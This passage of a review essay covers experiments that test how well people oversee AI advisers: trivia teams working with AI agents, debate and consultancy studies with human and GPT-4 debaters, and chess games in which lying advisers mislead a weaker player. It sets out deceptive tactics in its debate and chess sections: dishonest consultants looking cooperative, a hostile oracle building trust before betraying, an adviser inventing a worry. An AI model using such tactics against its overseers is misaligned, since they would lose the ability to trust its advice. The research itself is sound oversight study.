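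On the opening questions, an agent could press the buzzer without asking anyone. If it answered wrongly, the team lost five points and the chance to answer, so teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, though it still gave advice on later questions. After a clue about a man in a multi-coloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent immediately.

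Gor and colleagues call this choice delegation, because the team must decide whether to let the AI act before the team sees what it will do. They recorded 387 responses to opening questions. By their estimate, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, and teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But teams muted agents at the best moment only 9% of the time. They were too late 73% of the time and too early 18% of the time, and the early mutings came about ten questions too soon in a game of twenty. These figures depend partly on guesswork, since nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if an agent had been muted sooner.

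### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A team that answered an opening question correctly moved on to a three-part bonus question. For each part, the human players first agreed on an answer and recorded it. They then saw answers from their two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. For one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They answered nitrogen, while one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team correctly kept nitrogen as its final answer.

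Gor and colleagues had the players' first answers on record, so they could see what the advice changed, which Feng and Boyd-Graber could not do in 2019. Across 1,440 decisions, the players' first answer was right 42.8% of the time, an AI agent picked at random from the team's two was right 59.4% of the time, and the team's final answer was right 81.7% of the time. Perfect selection between the two agents would have given only 77.6%. The teams did better because the players sometimes knew answers that both agents lacked, and because the teams sometimes reached a correct answer that nobody had proposed at first.

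Mistakes in using the advice were rare. Gor and colleagues put under-reliance at 3.9% of 998 decisions and over-reliance at 1.7% of 666, or about 39 and 11 mistakes. The denominators are puzzling because they add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study. The 998 also looks too large to be the number of cases in which the team was wrong and an AI was right. The accuracy figures imply about 550 such cases, which would make the under-reliance rate 7%.

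The over-reliance rate also depends on which decisions count as opportunities to over-rely. All 11 mistakes came from the 245 decisions in which the team began with the right answer and the two agents disagreed with each other, a rate of 4.5%. The team abandoned its correct answer in 12.9% of the 62 decisions in which neither agent supported it.

About half of all the under-reliance in the tournaments occurred when the team was wrong, one agent agreed with it and the other agent had the right answer. This happened in 31 decisions, and teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them (64.5%). In the other 967 decisions, the under-reliance rate was 2.0%.

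Gor and colleagues attribute the 64.5% to confirmation bias, but it may have been reasonable for teams to keep their answer. Their breakdown implies that the team was right in at least 183 decisions where one agent agreed with it and the other did not. Taking the counts at face value, and leaving aside cases in which everyone was wrong, teams in this position were right about 85% of the time. Switching whenever one agent objected would have lost far more correct answers than it gained. To do better, a team would have had to tell from the explanations when the objecting agent was right.

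The players' own knowledge helped them do this. A researcher with trivia experience watched the recordings and noted why teams chose their answers. When the agents disagreed and a team revised its answer, the team relied on its own knowledge of the subject in about three-quarters of cases, and was then right about 91% of the time. The few choices based on the agents' confidence scores were right only about half the time. But experienced players also tended to accept explanations that contained quotations or that repeated words from the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

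Expertise also affects how often each kind of mistake is possible. By definition, people can over-rely only when they start with the right answer. Crowdworkers who know few of the answers would have few chances to do so, mostly on easy questions. They might also show little under-reliance, because they would have few answers of their own to defend. When trivia teams started with a wrong answer and the AI had the correct one, they failed to take it 1.1% of the time if they were unsure of their own answer and 16.9% of the time if they were confident. Two participant pools could therefore differ in these rates because of what they knew at the start, even if both treated advice the same way.

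### Skill at trivia and skill at using AI

Teams seemed to improve with practice. When the two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end. Gor and colleagues take this as evidence that players learned to tell good answers from bad ones. Some of the improvement may instead have come from the tournament format. The weaker teams were out by the final knockout rounds, and the draft rules for those rounds gave the remaining teams a better chance of getting the agents they wanted. The questions also changed, because each round had its own theme.

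Teams of middling trivia skill best balanced over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI, while one strong team relied on it too little and one weak team too much. The only team that lost points by muting its agents was also strong, and it muted them too readily. These results cast doubt on the idea that recruiting experts is enough to get good overseers, but the evidence is thin. With nine teams, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 or larger to reach statistical significance. Gor and colleagues are also inconsistent, writing in one place that skilled teams were especially prone to trust an agent that agreed with them and in another that skilled players were better calibrated.

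In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) offer clearer evidence that knowledge and judgment are separate skills. They held 93 matches among 17 teams of experienced trivia players and three language models, including GPT-4. They also asked 15 players to answer after every clue and say whether they would buzz. For most of each question, three-quarters of these players were less accurate than the best models. But players were more likely than the models to buzz when their answer was right, and usually less likely to buzz when it was wrong. The players also varied widely, though all were experienced, so an experiment that recruits "trivia experts" as a single group may get different results depending on which experts take part.

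Gor and colleagues argue that crowdworkers judging unfamiliar subjects reveal little about how experts use AI in their own field. This is plausible, but their tournaments could not test it because they included no group of crowdworkers. The 2019 and 2022 experiments remain the direct comparisons between the two pools, with the differences in conditions described above.

### Questions that are hard for machines

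Trivia players have also helped researchers by writing questions. An experiment on trust needs an AI that is sometimes wrong in ways a person could notice, and experienced question writers are good at writing questions that produce such errors. Wallace and colleagues built a program that showed writers a model's guesses as they typed and the words that led to each guess. One writer began a question about Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answered correctly because the name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. When the writer instead described Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the model guessed Chopin.

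In this way 115 writers, mostly from the Quizbowl community, produced 1,213 questions. In a trial, human players got 89.7% of 60 new questions right and 84.2% of 60 ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. One model's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 32.4% on the first batch of new questions. The best Quizbowl program of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones.

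Crowdworkers have been less successful at this task. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) report in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* that crowdworkers in their preliminary work often wrote ambiguous questions, such as one about who led the final siege of Constantinople that didn't specify which siege. They turned to trivia writers instead, but kept only 182 of 399 questions after editors and players checked them for faults. For their tournaments, Gor and colleagues commissioned questions meant to be hard for people and AI in different ways, so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses. But 45% of the bonus questions were clearly harder for the humans, and only 11% were clearly harder for the AI.

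Such questions soon become easier for newer models. Sung and colleagues report that GPT-4 could answer 80% of the 2018 questions after seeing 60% of the clues. They hired experienced writers and editors to produce 243 harder questions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered fewer than half of these correctly until they had seen at least 90% of the clues. Both models are now old, so a new experiment on trust would need new questions, tested against the model its participants will use.

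## Role: who argues and who judges in debate experiments

Unlike experiments that pair a trivia player with an AI teammate, debate experiments have two roles to fill, arguing and judging. A researcher who can recruit a dozen student debaters and several hundred crowdworkers must decide whether the students would be more useful arguing or judging. Since 2022, researchers have tried freelance writers arguing before paid judges, students in both roles, and AI systems arguing before people with and without training.

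### Freelance writers and judges who could read the story

The first two experiments used QuALITY, a test of questions about short stories that was also used in the sandwiching trial. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing platform Upwork. Each writer read a story and argued for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, which brought their pay to about $21 an hour.

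The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to decide and could search the whole story during that time. In one condition they had only the story, in a second they also had the quotations, and in a third they had the arguments as well. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each right answer, or about $16 an hour for someone who was right 65% of the time.

The quotations made judges more accurate, but the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the quotations had done better than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable because one argument in every pair defended a wrong answer, whereas judges could click on a quotation to see it in context.

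The researchers included trick questions to catch inattentive workers, and workers who spent longer on the task were no more accurate than faster ones. Laziness therefore does not obviously explain the result, and a larger bonus for effort might not have improved accuracy much.

The two sides in this experiment never answered each other, which removes much of the point of a debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of rebuttals and chose the judges more carefully. They advertised on Upwork and asked applicants for two short pieces of writing, one a persuasive story about their favourite fruit. Of 144 applicants, they rated 56 as strong and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers. They then kept the 16 who performed best in a pilot. Ten freelance writers (twelve according to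 the paper's appendix) wrote the rebuttals for about $20 an hour.

These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. With the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to 13.3% with the arguments and 13.7% without them. The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either set of bonuses.

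Using better judges therefore did not make the arguments useful. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and gave them more than seven out of ten on average, so the arguments were not obviously poor. Some judges told the researchers that they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive, or because they thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded better.

### Student debaters in both roles

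Michael and colleagues gave debaters a more important part by hiding the story from the judge. They recruited 12 members of the New York University debate team, all of whom had competed for at least a year. The other seven participants were a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years and six members of the research team, three of whom had debating experience. Everyone both argued and judged, but nobody judged two questions about the same story.

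Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software verified as exact. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. On average, debates lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

In one example, a Russian agent in a spy story, Pashkov, sells small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. The other argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and the judge at first put 70% on this answer. The first debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge finished 99% sure of the scapegoat answer, which was correct. A different judge heard only a consultant arguing for the wrong answer to the same question, and did not reach the right one.

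Across the experiment, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). One more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised the p-value to about 0.06, and it was 0.049 when the researchers allowed for differences between judges.

The researchers repeated both methods with GPT-4, then a leading model, in place of the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of the consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and judges rated it much worse than the students at answering an opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

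The judges came from the same small group throughout, so this comparison is the experiment's best evidence about the debater's role. It suggests that debate helps more when the advisers argue and lie well. Debate beat consultancy by ten points with human advisers and trailed it by two with GPT-4, but this 12-point difference has a standard error of about eight points and could be due to chance.

### Mistakes by debaters and by judges

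Michael and colleagues also read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and classified what had gone wrong. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. A session could have several faults.

In 11 of the 24 debates, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story. The researchers concluded that stronger debaters would make judges more accurate. Judges also made many mistakes. In nine debates the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in seven the dishonest debater exploited the judge's false intuitions. In six the judge stopped after one round, and in two more the judge stopped immediately after changing sides, before either debater could reply.

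The most common problem in consultancy, found in 13 of the 25 cases, was that the judge could not get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent who had read the story could have supplied that evidence.

These counts show that experience in competitive debating does not make people patient or attentive judges, but they do not show that debating skill matters more in one role than in the other. Some of the judges' mistakes have simple fixes that do not depend on who is recruited, such as requiring another round whenever a judge changes sides. The classification involved a good deal of judgment, and the four researchers who made it had argued and judged in the experiment.

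Judges differed widely in accuracy. The better half were right in at least 90% of the human debates they judged, and the best two judged a total of 36 debates without a mistake. Some of this spread must be luck, because each person judged only a small number of debates. If much of it is skill, choosing good judges within a group could matter as much as choosing the group.

### Tournament habits and the search for truth

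The NYU participants met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong, and Michael and colleagues recorded the resulting advice. The advice gives some idea of which habits experienced debaters found useful when the aim was to reach a true answer.

Tournament debaters learn to defend whichever side they are assigned, which prepares them well to play a dishonest AI. Dishonest consultants were advised to look cooperative, especially when the judge became suspicious, and to reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. These tactics do not help the judge, but an experiment needs someone to try them.

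The advice to judges was mostly about taking control of the evidence. A judge facing a single consultant should describe how the story might go if the other answer were true, because the consultant then has to look for passages that contradict it. Judges should choose which quotations to see in full, and could also ask for random passages. They should not trust consultants merely for engaging with their questions.

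Another tournament convention is that an unanswered argument counts as conceded. The judge in the Pashkov debate applied it, noting that the second debater "hasn't contested any of it". The convention helps judges find the truth when both sides can answer every important point, but a debater may also leave a point unanswered because they ran out of space or missed it. In five of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to respond properly to the other side.

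Participants also came to punish obvious lies severely, although nobody had told them to. The original proposal for debate made this a rule, on the theory that the best honest debaters would never need to lie. But human debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one debater on the honest side lied on purpose because it seemed likely to help. In two of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had caught the honest side saying something false.

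A debater's polish can also mislead the judge. In three of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge relied on superficial features of the debaters' behavior, and in two the judge gave in to rhetoric. The researchers instructed GPT-4 not to spend words announcing the structure of its argument or trying to sound like a formal debater. They wanted direct claims supported by quotations, which are easier for a judge to use than a formal debating style.

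### Why the NYU experiments cannot be compared by participant pool

It is tempting to conclude that debate failed with freelancers and succeeded with student debaters. But much else changed between the experiments.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 14 freelance writers | Freelance writers rebutting the earlier arguments | 19 people, mostly student debaters |
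| Judges | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | The best 16 of 32 freelancers | The same 19 people |
| What the judge could read | The whole story, for 90 seconds | The whole story, for up to five minutes | Only the debaters' quotations |
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Feedback to judges | Whether each answer was right | The bonus earned on each question | The right answer, and group reviews of mistakes |
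| What debate had to beat | The story and quotations alone | The story and quotations alone | A single adviser, wrong half the time |

The last row of the table alone could explain the different results. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who can already search the story. Michael and colleagues tested whether two advisers are better than one when the judge has no other source. Even with the same participants, debate could easily fail the first test and pass the second.

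Hiding the story also made it easier to detect any help from the debaters. Without them, the NYU judges could do little more than guess, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. The earlier judges were already right about three-quarters of the time with the story and quotations, so arguments could improve their accuracy less. The NYU experiment never showed judges quotations without arguments, so some of its 84% accuracy may come from the quotations, which were what helped in 2022.

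Michael and colleagues attribute the different results to the length of the debates, the judge's questions and the hidden story. They do not mention the participants. The students may well have argued better than the freelancers, but showing this would require giving both groups the same stories, rules and judges.

### AI debaters and trained annotators

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden story but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now far behind the best models. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate lasted three rounds, and software again marked which quotations were genuine.

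The human judges came from Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and earned $35 an hour. The researchers wanted fluent English and good general reasoning, and did not ask for debating experience. They trained 30 people for a week on easier questions with the answers shown. After another week of testing, they removed people who agreed least with the other judges or wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They did not select judges for accuracy because they wanted a method that would work on hard questions without labelled answers. Ranking the judges by accuracy afterwards gave much the same order.

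Paying people well did not ensure that they understood the incentives. During training, the researchers showed judges a score based on a proper scoring rule, but many concluded that they should always state maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score and had everyone complete a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus.

In the main test, judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. With debate, these annotators were at least as accurate as the NYU group had been with human debaters, and ten points more accurate than that group had been with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues used better AI debaters and slightly different questions, so this comparison does not show that the annotators were better judges than the students. But the results show that judges can do this task well without a background in competitive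 debating if researchers train and screen them.

The experiment by Khan and colleagues also addresses one difference between the earlier studies, which is whether judges could question the debaters. The same judges could ask questions between rounds in some debates and saw only a finished transcript in others. Their accuracy was the same either way, so the judge's questions probably don't explain why the NYU debates succeeded, unless human debaters make better use of questions than GPT-4 Turbo did.

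The clearest evidence on debating skill comes from tests of 20 AI debaters of varying ability, with other AI models as judges. As debaters became more persuasive, the side with the right answer gained a larger advantage and judges became more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. When the researchers read the debates that human judges got wrong, the most common fault was a weak argument from the honest side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. This matches what happened among the students, and it suggests that spending on better debaters would have helped more than spending on better judges, at least with the models of that time.

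### Judges without the skill in question

A supervisor of advanced AI may lack the skill to understand the evidence at all, whereas a person who has not read a story lacks only information, which a single quotation can supply. Researchers at New York University tried to recreate this lack of skill by asking people who could not program to judge debates about computer code. They abandoned the project after two pilots, which are described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*.

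Each question showed a piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the correct output. Five non-programmers took part, all of whom had worked on the experiment by Khan and colleagues. They could use a search engine to check what the AI advisers said. Each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies.

The debaters caused the difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both trained to be helpful and honest, could not argue well enough for wrong answers on easy questions. On harder questions, the model with the right answer made too many mistakes. Judges did so well in consultancy that debate had little deception to overcome, so the researchers did not count the result as evidence against debate. Recruiting better judges would have left even less deception to overcome.

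The judges visited fewer than one website per session on average, although checking facts was the obvious defence against a persuasive liar. Five people are too few to show whether this was typical. The lies were weak, so the judges may have had little need to search, or they may not have known what to look for.

### Crowdworkers judging Claude Opus 4.5

By 2026, AI debaters could change the beliefs of people who did not know the subject well. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges were participants from Prolific. The researchers did not select judges for skill beyond Prolific's filters for language and approval rate, and did not train them. Each person judged only once.

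Participants first chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development. One pair was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded research and then concluded that such flight was not viable. Participants then read three rounds of debate, with at most 100 words from each side per round, and chose again. They were told not to look anything up.

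Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy nevertheless raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The number of people who changed their minds shows where the benefit came from.

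| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong and changed to the right answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right and changed to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that people who began with the right answer usually kept it, even though one debater argued against it. Debate was no better at correcting people who began with the wrong answer. A lone consultant moved people towards the truth and away from it about equally often, as one would expect if people tended to believe whatever they heard.

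This is encouraging for using crowdworkers, since the protection did not depend on training or a special interest in argument. But the judges' final answers were right on only 53 of 92 two-way choices, which is not reliably better than guessing. The debate group also began ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more wrong answers to correct. Pay differed too, averaging about £17 an hour for debate and £11.50 for consultancy, partly because the researchers adjusted payments during the study.

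The gap between 57.6% and the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported does not measure how much worse crowdworkers are than trained annotators, because only Khan's judges had verified quotations from a story that settled the question. Carro's judges had to decide between conflicting claims about the world with no source to check. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde's commercial service and the other denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. A judge who had never heard of Concorde could rely only on what the two debaters said. Training might teach such a judge to notice evasions, but it could not supply the missing evidence.

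Researchers can afford to ask several crowdworkers to judge the same debate, an advantage over using a small debate team. Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate in a chat room did not make people more accurate than they were right after reading it. Independent votes from cheap judges may therefore be a better use of money than discussion, though the researchers assembled the voting groups afterwards from data collected for other purposes.

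Judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. Across the debate and deliberation conditions, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 74.0% of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An experimenter could discard less confident verdicts, but this would leave many questions undecided.

Rahman and colleagues also studied human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People are likely to hold stronger views on these subjects than on mirror life. They divided the judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones, and found that debate did better than consultancy. According to Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy rose less than in their own study, though it also started higher. Debate can therefore help when judges already have opinions. The NYU experiment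 could not test this because its judges had no reason to favour either answer about an unfamiliar story.

### Human debaters as stand-ins for strong AI

Researchers first used human debaters because no AI system could yet debate well enough. Hackenburg and colleagues later found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. A student debater is therefore likely to be less persuasive than the systems that a judge will have to supervise.

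This matters most for claims about safety. Judges who can see through a student's lies may still fall for better ones. Michael and colleagues acknowledged this risk even though GPT-4 was plainly worse than their debaters. They wrote that their dishonest debaters might have missed a winning strategy or given up too easily, and that perhaps only a good AI debater under strong pressure to win would find it. The 84% accuracy in their experiment is therefore not a reliable forecast for debates between current models.

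An honest debater must not only be persuasive but also find the flaw in an opponent's case and show it to someone who cannot check it alone. A system that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at this. A model that argues well may also give itself away when assigned a falsehood. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to defend a consistent general position because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards agreement and differ only in wording.

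People will lie when the rules of a game call for it, and they can explain afterwards how they did it. Student debaters could therefore help design dishonest strategies for AI systems and look for tactics that a model trained to be honest does not try. Their debates can also serve as examples for models. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,063 winning turns from the NYU debates, though the resulting model could not produce convincing debates.

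For most new experiments, the more useful question is whether competitive debaters make better judges. They have practice in following a long exchange and noticing what one side has left unanswered, but they may also reward skilful argument for its own sake. None of these experiments can answer this question, because none showed the same debates to both experienced debaters and crowdworkers. Now that AI can supply the arguments, researchers could make this comparison without asking students to read science fiction and argue for false claims about it.

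## Skill gap: chess players advised by honest and lying experts

The New York University code experiment was meant to study judges who lacked a skill, but its AI advisers lied too badly to fool them. Chess makes such judges easier to study. Players already have ratings, computer programs can check the advice, and researchers can choose how much stronger the advisers are than the player.

### Ratings, gaps and right answers

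Chess organisations and websites rate players with the system that Arpad Elo devised, or with close relatives of it. A rating is a prediction about results. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For a player who is 200 points stronger, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, so the expected score is 1/1.32, or 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 700 gives 0.98. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise.

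Chess ratings are comparable only among people who play in the same pool. Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, aimed a chess exercise at players rated below 1900 on the website Lichess, 1700 on Chess.com or 1500 by the international federation. If those limits are roughly equivalent, subtracting a federation rating from a Lichess rating could give a gap of 400 points between two equally skilled players.

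Once everyone is rated on the same scale, the researcher can set the skill gap by fixing the AI's strength. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes a study of 21 chess-club members with ratings from 400 to 2200. Each played with an AI partner fixed at 1500, so the partner ranged from 1,100 points stronger than the human to 700 points weaker. Participants did not know how strong it was.

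Chess programs, known as engines, play far better than any human, so researchers can use them to check within seconds whether advice was good. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) chose chess partly for this reason in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, but they show that an engine's top-ranked move is not always the best advice. The ranking assumes perfect play afterwards, which a weaker player may not manage.

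Narayanan and colleagues instead estimate Q(s, a), a player's expected result after making move a in position s and then continuing at their own level. They compare it with V(s), the player's expected result without help. If the AI may step in only once, it should do so where Q(s, a) − V(s) is largest. Suppose a sacrifice wins with perfect play, but this player would average only 0.4 after it and 0.6 after a quiet move. The quiet move is better advice, even though the engine ranks it lower.

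A program trained on 256 million positions from Lichess estimated these values. In a study of 20 players and 600 games, moves chosen this way significantly improved the results of weak and middling players, and worked as well as the engine's choices for strong ones. This makes it harder to grade advisers with an engine, because an honest adviser who recommends a simple second-best move can look like a mild saboteur.

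### The proposal for chess oracles

The idea of using chess to practise dealing with untrustworthy AI goes back at least to Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. They define an oracle as an AI system that can only send and receive messages, and imagine a chess player advised by one much stronger than either player. Some oracles want the player to win and others want the player to lose. The player knows the probability of getting each kind, and a hostile one is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

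Miller and colleagues wanted to train the oracles with an AI in the player's place and bring in people afterwards. As with the trivia teams' bonus answers, the player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then keep it or switch to one the oracle proposed. Researchers could vary the chance that the oracle was friendly and see when players stopped listening. If players gave up on oracles that were friendly 40% of the time, that would be a worse sign for human oversight than if they gave up only below 20%.

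An honest oracle may have trouble proving that it is honest. In one example from the paper, a player may open two of many doors, and an oracle suggests a door before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A hostile oracle would never reveal the great prize, because no later suggestion could offset the player's gain. A player who finds the great prize by following the first suggestion can therefore trust the second.

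Suppose instead that one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens it second, and that the trap takes away much more than the prize is worth. A hostile oracle would reveal the prize to gain the player's trust, so good advice at the start doesn't show that the oracle is honest. Chess is more like this version, because a single blunder can lose a game after thirty good moves.

### Two games of Deception Chess

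In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a similar experiment on Facebook. A chess player would get advice from three experts, two of whom were lying. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether people could have AI systems do alignment research for them if they couldn't tell whether the work was sound. A user called Zane then asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in AI safety. Zane's version also needed an opponent who would normally beat the player but lose to the advisers.

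Zane (2023), in *Deception Chess*, reported the first game, and a report of the second followed.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, about 800–900 on the US federation's scale | Max, a beginner |
| Advisers | About 1500–1600 on the same scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Honest adviser | Zane | Conor |
| Lying advisers | Aphyer and Adam | Blake and Henri |
| Opponent | The program Komodo 12, which Zane put at 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, listed at 1400 on Chess.com |
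| Time limit | Three hours | Three hours |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

Even the gap of about 700 points in Game 1 was too small for Zane's purposes. A lead of 350 points gives an expected score of only 0.88, so an opponent rated halfway between the player and the advisers would still sometimes lose to the player and sometimes beat the advisers.

Alex sent the advisers a screenshot after each move, and they argued in a group chat about what he should do next. On move 17 he took Adam's suggestion to advance a pawn, which was his first big mistake. On move 21 Zane, who was honest, recommended moving the queen to a central square. Aphyer privately agreed that this was the best move, and so invented a worry that the queen would get trapped there. Alex believed Aphyer and chose a more cautious move. An engine later showed that the invented worry was correct and that the honest advice might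 have lost the game.

Komodo then made several simple mistakes and Alex won. Yet he put a 70% probability on Aphyer, who was lying, being the honest adviser. Like the hostile oracle in the game with the trap, Aphyer had given mostly good advice to betray him later, but Komodo's mistakes came too soon for the plan to work. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough to ruin Alex's position.

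Alex said he focused on judging the moves and didn't try to test the advisers. He found it easier to pick the better of two suggestions than to think of a good move himself. He also took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. This makes sense when only two of them are lying, because the honest adviser must also be recommending the move. It is less useful if the honest adviser often makes mistakes like Zane's on move 21.

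Based on Zane's rating estimates, Alex's expected score against this opponent without advice was about 0.09. His win is some evidence that the advice helped, though the opponent's poor play may explain it equally well.

In Game 2, Max sometimes misunderstood chess notation, and on move 15 he moved the wrong pawn as a result. He made the decisive mistake on move 22, after Blake suggested capturing a rook with a knight. Conor insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the group was short of time and Max captured the rook immediately. Komodo took his queen and checkmated him twelve moves later.

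Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but once he knew, he correctly named Henri as the second with 90% confidence. Alex won despite trusting the wrong adviser. Max lost although he could identify both liars by the end, but he may have become sure about Blake only after losing his queen.

These two games are anecdotes and cannot show how often people see through lying advisers. They differed in almost every way, so they also cannot show that the larger skill gap caused the loss. Zane hoped to run more and longer games but never organised a third.

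Recruitment was the main obstacle. The volunteers on LessWrong ranged from people who had barely played since childhood to a titled master, but each game needed one weak player and three much stronger ones, all free for the same three hours. One volunteer with an estimated rating of 1270 expected to be too strong for the player's role and too weak for an adviser's. LordWilmgaddark appealed for more people in the Chess.com thread *Deception chess*, saying few had signed up and skilled advisers were especially scarce. The organiser later cancelled the experiment, according to a message in the same thread. A huge community of players may therefore provide few participants, particularly when the experiment is much slower than the game they enjoy.

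### The dispute over the beginner's confusion

Zane thought that Max's trouble with notation and the short time limit made Game 2 harder to interpret. One reader on LessWrong objected that these difficulties were part of the problem the experiment was supposed to imitate. People who rely on AI for alignment research will also be confused, short of time, and prone to mistakes in their code and algebra, and preventing such mistakes is part of an adviser's job. It would be useful to know if the honest adviser could not persuade Max to stop for a few minutes and learn the notation, or was afraid that the suggestion would look suspicious.

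Another reader replied that a beginner who kept misreading the moves would lose even with three honest advisers, and that nobody would ask someone who had never written code to align an advanced AI. The first reader answered that everyone may understand the skills needed for that job about as poorly as a non-programmer understands Python. Zane agreed with the second reader, arguing that real overseers would know their goal even if they were unsure how to reach it.

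One of the original volunteers had suggested separating the effects of confusion and lying by having the same player also play with only honest advisers. If beginners lost those games too, confusion would be enough to explain their losses, but if they won, the lying would explain the difference. The first reader could still look at how beginners did overall when liars were present, since that is closer to the situation people will face. In Game 2, notation does not explain the blunder on move 22, because Max made exactly the move Blake proposed.

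### Willis's chess debates

Willis tried a quicker format in November 2023. Readers saw a chess position and a debate between two imaginary AIs, one honest and one deceptive, and had to choose a move. Willis wrote the arguments for both.

In the first debate, the honest AI recommended keeping the queens on the board, and the deceptive one recommended exchanging them. A reader with a US rating of 2100, well above the intended limit, chose the exchange and called the honest AI's objection to it "total nonsense". Another, rated 1900 on Chess.com, also chose the exchange. A third, rated about 1450, first sided with the honest AI but switched because its main argument was a sequence of moves too long to check. A player rated about 1400 leaned towards the honest AI because the deceptive one had overlooked one of White's possible replies. Willis later admitted that the two moves were close in strength,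 which made the position a poor test.

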